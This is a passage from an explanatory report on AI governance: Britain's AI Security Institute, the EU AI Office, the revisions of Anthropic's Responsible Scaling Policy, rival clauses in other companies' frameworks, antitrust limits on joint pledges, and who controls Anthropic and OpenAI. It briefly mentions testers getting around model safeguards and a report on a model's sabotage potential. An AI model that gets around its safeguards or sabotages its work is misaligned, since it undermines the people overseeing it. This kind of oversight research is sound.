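Finally, the companies had little reason to lobby against the institute. It can't delay a launch, and it gives developers something close to free expert help. Its testers have found ways around the safeguards on OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the companies then fixed those weaknesses.

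None of this shows that the institute could survive a hostile government. Labour had criticised the Conservatives for doing too little about AI, so the 2024 election replaced the institute's founders with politicians who said they wanted to strengthen it. A party that saw AI safety as an obstacle to growth could cut the institute's £66 million without a specific vote in Parliament, or keep the staff and have them work only on fraud.

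### If a company refused

A developer that stopped cooperating with the British institute would break no law. The institute couldn't demand documents, enter a building or delay a model's release. It could tell the public or ministers, but ministers have no general power to block a model either. It could still test the model after release like any other customer, and it needs no permission to study models whose weights are freely available. But it would lose access to the developer's unreleased models, and with it the chance to find problems before the public is exposed to them.

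Companies are most likely to refuse the institute access when access matters most. A company has little to fear from a test it expects to pass. But if its staff find something alarming a week before a major launch, an outside test could do the company serious harm, while refusing would cause only some embarrassment. The institute's good record of access comes mostly from occasions when both sides wanted the same thing.

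In the European Union, a company that made the same refusal could be fined or barred from the market. Yet the British institute published tests of Mythos's hacking ability in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model, while the Commission was still asking for access to it. Anthropic trusted the British testers and got useful results from them. The Commission had a stronger formal claim to access, but its powers had not yet taken effect and it had less to offer Anthropic in return.

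### Hard to repeal, or worth keeping

The Act is hard to repeal, and its frontier rules would still apply if a European government turned against it. But that protection covers only the Act's text, not the AI Office's staffing. The Commission, Parliament and Council never had to agree on whether the Office should have 36 evaluators or 160, and if it is too small to check what companies send it, the Act could remain in force with very little effect.

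The British institute has roughly three times as many technical staff as the AI Office's evaluation unit. Its position depends on each new minister deciding that it is worth the money. This gives it a strong reason to stay competent, but also a reason to avoid offending anyone, since it might lose its access or budget after a harsh report. There is no public sign that the institute has softened its findings, but a legal right of access would remove the worry that it might.

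Combining the two would cost little. Britain could give its existing team the right to test any frontier model before release, much as Kyle proposed in 2024, and the EU could hire another hundred evaluators for less than the maximum fine on a single large developer. Neither step requires new knowledge about AI. But Britain would risk annoying Washington, and European governments would have to find the money in a budget that farmers, regions and defence ministries also compete for.

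## Safety pledges by AI companies

Britain's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only because developers let it. Most promises developers make about their own conduct are also voluntary. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which included a pledge to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed training its next model, although its policy no longer required it to.

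### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a capability threshold with the safeguards the company must have ready.

| Level | Capability threshold | Needed to train or keep the model | Needed to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (models in 2023) | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to matter | Security against opportunistic thieves | Usage rules, and training to refuse harmful requests |
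| 3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself unaided | Security that criminals are unlikely to beat and that states can beat only at significant expense | Expert testers try for many hours and fail to get seriously dangerous help |
| 4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained a level 3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

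Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the warning threshold would be 10. A model that passed at 9 units would next be tested at 36, where it would trigger the warning while still well below 60.

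In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training a model if tests indicated dangerous capabilities before the necessary safeguards were ready. The pause would last until Anthropic had either shown the warning to be false or put the safeguards in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

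Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The company could also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. According to a footnote, catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk.

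### Smaller changes first

When Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024, it still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But the new version broadened the exception to that commitment, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI. A footnote now let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

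Anthropic also admitted some small breaches of the first version. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists a round of tests that finished three days late, tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one set of tests not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged the risk minimal. The new version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. These changes are defensible because rushed tests are often bad, but Anthropic made its rules match its practice mainly by relaxing the rules.

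In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below. On 14 May it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard. Eight days later it activated level 3 safeguards for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4.

Activation of the level 3 standard is the best evidence that the policy worked. To meet the standard, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build them. Anthropic kept its pledge at this level, where it says it could meet the standard at a reasonable cost.

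### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause | Publish the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| Safeguards already in place | Level 3 | Level 3, kept regardless of what rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Expected at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
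| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No longer a threshold |
| Public goals | None required | A "Frontier Safety Roadmap", with goals but no "hard commitments" |
| Overall risk assessment | None required regularly | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept the anonymous channel for staff to report suspected violations and the officer who oversees the policy. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival adopts, if the cost is comparable.

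Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In one, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither situation seems likely soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

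Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and then gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a public report, but guarantees the full report to only 200 employees. Previously, all regular staff would have seen it.

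### The threshold arrives

The July version also redefined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as passed if the pace of progress doubles compared with the fastest long period before AI helped much, and if AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if training normally becomes 9 times more effective in a year, it would have to become 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective. The definition excludes cases where AI helps a great deal but other things slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

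By autumn Anthropic was close to this threshold or past it. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, reviewed the company's August Risk Report with access to private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already passed the early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thinks the company has already passed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

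The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it reached a threshold like this without the required safeguards, unless it used its footnote about rivals. Under the new policy, reaching the threshold brings planned work on security and monitoring, as well as an outside review if the company has heavily redacted its Risk Report. The new policy requires a delay only in the two situations above.

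### Why Anthropic let go of the pause

Anthropic's main reason is competition. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The tests left room for doubt. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

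Finally, the company said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it might not be able to build some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The timing allows a less generous interpretation. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model did not pass the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company abolished the threshold. Time inconsistency would predict this, but one would equally expect it if the tests really were too ambiguous to rely on so heavily, and Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

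### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but says the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. That fairly describes the 2024 version, but the 2023 version made an exception only for an extreme emergency and stated in a footnote that rivals' conduct was not an excuse.

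The sharpest criticism came in November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using safety as a brand while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led the statement, which has more than 1,000 signatories. They include people who want to stop AI development and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed it up, so the statement shows a loss of trust more clearly than what Anthropic should have done. The word "quietly" does not fairly describe version 3.0, which the company announced and explained at length, though it fits the footnotes of 2024 and 2025 better.

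Williams and Freund also began with a negative view but became more positive. They think a public pause would have drawn attention to the danger in a way a Risk Report can't, and they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the new reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They suggest it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

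Anthropic changed its pause pledge through the procedure it had announced in advance, and no public evidence shows that it refused a pause the policy required, so strictly speaking it did not break the pledge. But outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that its maker can withdraw when it is about to become difficult to keep, and this one lasted two years and five months. The company's own directors had the power to withdraw it, and the main consequence they faced was criticism.

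### The game between two companies

The table below shows why the argument about rivals is persuasive. Companies A and B each have a profitable model with inadequate safeguards, and each must decide whether to hold it back. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B would rather both hold back (a payoff of 3 each) than both release (1 each). But whatever B does, A does better by releasing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each. Two years earlier, when neither had such a model, both could sincerely have promised to hold back.

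Suppose that breaking a promise lowers a company's payoff by 2, through fines or lost trust. If both companies have promised, A gets only 2 by releasing while B holds back, and −1 if both release. Holding back is then better whatever the other company does, so both hold back and each gets 3. But if only A has promised, A holds back, B releases, and A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without the promise. Anthropic made roughly this complaint about its old policy.

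Suppose two companies make a conditional promise, under which each incurs the penalty only if it releases while the other is holding back. Each then does best by copying the other, so both hold back if they expect restraint and both release if they expect a release. The result therefore depends on whether each can see what the other is doing.

These are the companies' payoffs, and the public's can differ. If each unsafe release independently carries a 10% chance of disaster, two releases carry a 19% chance, so the public gains from A's restraint even if B goes ahead. Anthropic's argument holds only if its absence would make matters much worse, for example by making the remaining developer so careless that its release alone carries more than a 19% chance of disaster. That could happen, since a leading company can influence its rivals' habits and the law. But nobody has measured this effect,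 and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to overestimate it.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would, on its own, delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts on human intentions and values). The delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

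Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One day's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had been volatile since their debut eleven days earlier. Even so, the rise counts against the idea that restraint always lowers a company's share price, and it suggests that the 0 in the table may be too pessimistic for a short delay by a leading company.

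A six-week delay is a significant sacrifice when competitors are only months behind. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

But Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, so Anthropic did not stop because a model had failed a test. The company chose when the delay started and will decide when it ends. It is also trying out a 14-day version of the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants written into law. A company that delays by choice may be just as safe for those six weeks as one that is keeping a promise, but its rivals and the public can't count on it to delay again.

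### Clauses about rivals

Other leading developers had accounted for competitors' actions in their safety frameworks before Anthropic's rewrite. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

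Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 was vaguer. It said the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's safeguards do less good if the rest of the field has none.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, defined danger by comparison with other models, based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's might no longer count as uniquely dangerous. Anthropic had rejected this kind of reasoning in its 2023 footnote.

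Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, but together they can let one developer's weak safeguards give every company an excuse to relax its own. If a fourth company releases a poorly safeguarded model, Meta's model then adds little that is unique, Google can cite the state of the field, and OpenAI can start checking whether its conditions are met. OpenAI's clause is the hardest to abuse because it requires the company to announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the developer it cites, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions.

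### Weak promises, hidden conduct and broken promises

Three studies have graded the industry. They measured different things, so a low score means something different in each.

| Study | What it graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration | Average just over half; OpenAI highest, at 83% |
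| Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | The written safety frameworks of 12 companies, against 65 criteria | From 8% to 35% |
| Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) | Eight companies' safety practices, on 35 indicators | From C+ (Anthropic and OpenAI) to D− |

Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what they had made public. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. But a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail, so a zero may mean that the company broke its promise, kept its security measures private, or both. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they keep their promises in a form that others can verify.

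Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. Hardly any framework quantified how much risk the company would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The researchers calculate that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already found in other companies' frameworks. A company that scores 8% has promised little, but it may be keeping all the promises it made.

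Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence for the index from public documents and a survey of the companies, and eight outside experts graded the companies. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that is smarter than people. The institute itself advocates restrictions on AI development. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models and later campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. The outside panel limits the effect of those views on the grades, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators. The ranking of companies is probably more reliable than the absolute grades.

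Clear breaches are easier to find when a promise includes a number or a date, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team doing that research in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months, and missed the deadline.

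### Promising together

If neither company in the table will hold back alone, the obvious remedy is for both to promise restraint at the same time. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios reported that Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

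The leaders' support came with large conditions. In his November essay, Amodei recalls the three steps that he had proposed:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of an employee.
2. Democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks safety cooperation with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first. Amodei still considers a general pause unworkable and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. None of the leaders publicly promised to stop on a given date if the others did, so these calls were not yet conditional promises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the speed of research.

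The companies have signed one joint document, the White House accord of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord did not call for a slowdown, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

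Evaluators inside the companies may be the most useful part of these arrangements, since a conditional promise works only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping theirs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows how this might work. Anthropic let the reviewers see extensive private data but redacted from the report most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Rival companies could therefore check each other's promises without sharing secrets, provided they trusted the same evaluator.

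### The antitrust problem

American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that companies didn't need to wait for a waiver to work on safety.

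The subscribers may struggle to win their case, because executives who publicly praise the same idea haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. But a joint pledge would need dates, inspections and a penalty for cheating in order to hold, and those features would make it look much more like the kind of agreement the law prohibits. Fear of such a case could therefore push companies towards promises too weak to have much effect.

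Regulators might help a little by telling companies which conversations are safe under antitrust law. Each company could also publish its own conditional promise without negotiating it with the others, although lawyers might still call that an invitation to collude. A law that set the same limit for every developer would be legally safer, because companies do not make a deal with each other by obeying a statute. The first company to hold back would also not have to trust the second to do the same.

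## Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's directors could withdraw its pause pledge because the pledge was only company policy. A company's charter, its founding legal document, is usually harder to change, and it sets out who chooses the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given part of the power to choose directors to people who are supposed to put humanity ahead of shareholders. At Anthropic, they are the trustees of a body with no financial stake in the company, while at OpenAI they are the directors of a charity that owns a large part of the business.

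OpenAI's charity has much stronger legal powers than Anthropic's trust. Its board used those powers to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned to the job within five days.

### What public benefit status changes

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". The 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). Either wording would fit almost any decision an AI developer is likely to make.

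Public benefit status mainly permits directors to do things that shareholders might otherwise challenge. According to Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they thought he would run the company badly. In his view, public benefit status exists to avoid that situation (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

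The balancing rule is a weak duty. A director satisfies it by making an informed decision, without a conflict of interest, that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board that held back a risky model to protect the public would meet this standard, and a board that released the same model to pay for safety research very probably would too. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but Delaware doesn't require an outside audit.

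Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, though someone injured by a model might sue under other laws. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Because 2% of Anthropic would cost tens of billions of dollars, the $2 million threshold applies. That was about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83, so many investment funds could bring a case. Delaware lets a company drop its public benefit status if its board and a simple majority of the voting shares agree, unless its charter requires more.

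The main weakness of public benefit status, which Anthropic conceded in 2023, is that it allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap.

### A trust with a single share

The trust owns one share, called Class T, which gives it the right to elect certain directors. The share earns nothing and never expires. Legally, the trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and its aim matches the company's.

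Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must tell a committee of Anthropic's board in advance whom they plan to appoint.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had joined in January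 but was no longer a trustee by then.

Two founding trustees who have since left, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, were known for their work on AI risk. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, who teaches business ethics, observed that the trust seemed strong on foreign policy and economics but weak on loss of control over AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees need to judge people and can hire technical advisers, so this may be less of a criticism than it sounds, but they would have to recognise a technical warning when management disputed it.

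Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They get advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but if they object, they have to act through the directors they elect.

### Counting the seven seats

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Zinner, the company expected to raise about $117 billion after fees from the flotation and a private sale to suppliers. Just before the flotation, it issued another special share, Class F, to a company owned by its seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells later.

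By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders' ordinary shares amount to roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they would still keep their 50.1% of the vote. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their Class N shares normally have no vote. All Class A shareholders, including members of the public, share the remaining 49.9%.

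Ortutay's account of the filing divides the board like this:

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can empty them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | The trust |
| 3 | Shareholders generally, so in practice the founders | The same |
| 1 | The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent | Nobody, without the committee's consent |

Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control the nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the seven founders, sits on it. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors for this committee, but they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

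The trust alone can't replace a majority of Anthropic's board, even though Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it "generally" elects and removes one. The trustees can replace three directors by themselves. For a majority they need a fourth, but they can't remove the seventh director or install a new one unless the committee agrees. If the trustees conclude that a planned release is too dangerous and the board won't stop it, they therefore need the committee's agreement to replace a majority of the directors.

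The founders can't replace a majority of the board alone either. They choose three directors and can block a candidate for the seventh seat, but they can't nominate one. The seventh director, whom both sides had to accept, therefore has the deciding vote when the two sides disagree.

An empty seventh seat would favour the founders, because the trust's side would still need four votes to stop something. With three directors on each side, a motion to stop the release would fail and management would carry on. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), explains that the chief executive could also break a tie under the charter in force in October.

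Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. The trust lost that majority less than six weeks later, on 22 May, when one of those directors, Jay Kreps, stepped down. His seat was still empty in early October.

There is a reasonable case for giving the founders this much power. Investors can't vote out the board for delaying a model, as Anthropic did in November, and nobody can take over the company by buying shares on the market. The founders also say they care most about the mission. But the arrangement depends on the judgment of seven people who work closely together, and Anthropic's own leadership dropped the pause pledge. There is no public sign that the trust tried to stop them, though the trustees may have agreed that the pledge was unworkable.

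Founder control can also end. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then fill the three general seats, and the trust would be the strongest single group. KSL reports that the directors would start serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

### Who could overrule the trust

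Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that the trust's rules could be changed. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the original rules, which they helped write as the company's lawyers. The trustees could make changes with the shareholders' agreement or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the directors, with the directors' agreement. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. The lawyers call this a failsafe. Without it, trustees who choose their own successors would be accountable to nobody if they went badly wrong.

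AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic hadn't published the percentages. Amazon and Google might have held enough shares to reach them, and the threat alone could have discouraged trustees from opposing investors.

The flotation largely removes that worry about Amazon and Google, whose shares don't normally carry votes, but it creates a new one. Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can currently overrule the trust, but only with the employees' support. On this reading, everyone with the power to overrule the trust works for the company it is meant to oversee.

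Employees may be good guardians of Anthropic's safety commitments. Many joined because of the company's mission, and they would know about a dangerous shortcut before any trustee did. But they are also shareholders, and a long pause could cost them a lot of money.

Outsiders can do little to check how the trust works. In October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. According to Morley and colleagues, the right to go to court over the trust belongs to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither the company nor these shareholders represent the people an AI disaster would harm.

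### Pressure that needs no vote

Special shares protect Anthropic's managers from investors, but the company said it dropped its pause pledge because of competition, which no class of share protects against.

A charter also does not free Anthropic from its financial obligations. Zinner estimates its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Proceeds from the flotation would comfortably cover that first year, but later payments depend on revenue that a long pause would put at risk.

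Several suppliers own non-voting shares in Anthropic, but their contracts give them rights over when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used those rights to pressure Anthropic. These rights would matter most if the company were short of cash and wanted to slow down.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a business to raise money, limited how much investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in full control. The directors' duty was to humanity. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

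On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff and investors almost no detail. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

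OpenAI's board had an unlimited legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't use that right without destroying most of what it controlled. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode, found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although it didn't think Altman's conduct required his removal. Removal protection, which shields an agency's head from a president, deals with the opposite problem of an official who is too easy to dismiss.

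A board that learns from this might still be able to dismiss the head of an AI company. OpenAI's directors had no successor whom the staff would accept, and they barely explained their decision. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, said months later that he had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Had the directors said so at once, some employees might have hesitated to support him. WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, so it did not directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model.

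Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty if it ever opposed the founders. Anthropic's employees could also leave, and unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, they would have votes.

### The attorneys general step in

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. A group of former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. The attorneys general had a role because they enforce the rule that a charity's assets must serve its purpose. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

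OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation and dropped its limits on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft ended up with about 27%. Special voting rights let the foundation appoint all the company's directors and remove them at any time.

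The attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to oppose the deal:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee that answers to the foundation can require changes to a model, or halt its release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
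- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who don't sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than ordinary public benefit law because it doesn't let directors balance investors' interests against safety. A director who approved an unsafe release to please investors would break the rule, though someone would have to prove the motive. The safety committee also has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because it can act without first replacing a director.

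Critics doubt that the OpenAI Foundation will restrain the company. When the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so overruling the company would mean overruling their own decisions. The foundation now has two directors who aren't on the company's board, which is a small improvement, but they can't outvote the rest. The foundation's grants also depend on the value of its shares, which gives it a financial interest in growth that Anthropic's trustees don't have.

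Defenders of OpenAI's structure reply that a charity with a large stake and the right to dismiss every director is an unusually strong owner, and that overlapping directors at least know what is happening inside the company. The attorneys general, though they face elections and have other work to do, can watch both boards and don't own OpenAI shares.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk said he would appeal.

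OpenAI may follow Anthropic in going public. In June 2026 it said that it had confidentially filed for an IPO but that "it may be a while", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It was still private in mid-November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian of the mission | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Guardian's financial stake | None | About 26% in October 2025 |
| Directors it can replace alone | 3 of 7 | All |
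| Direct power to halt a release | None | Yes, through the safety committee |
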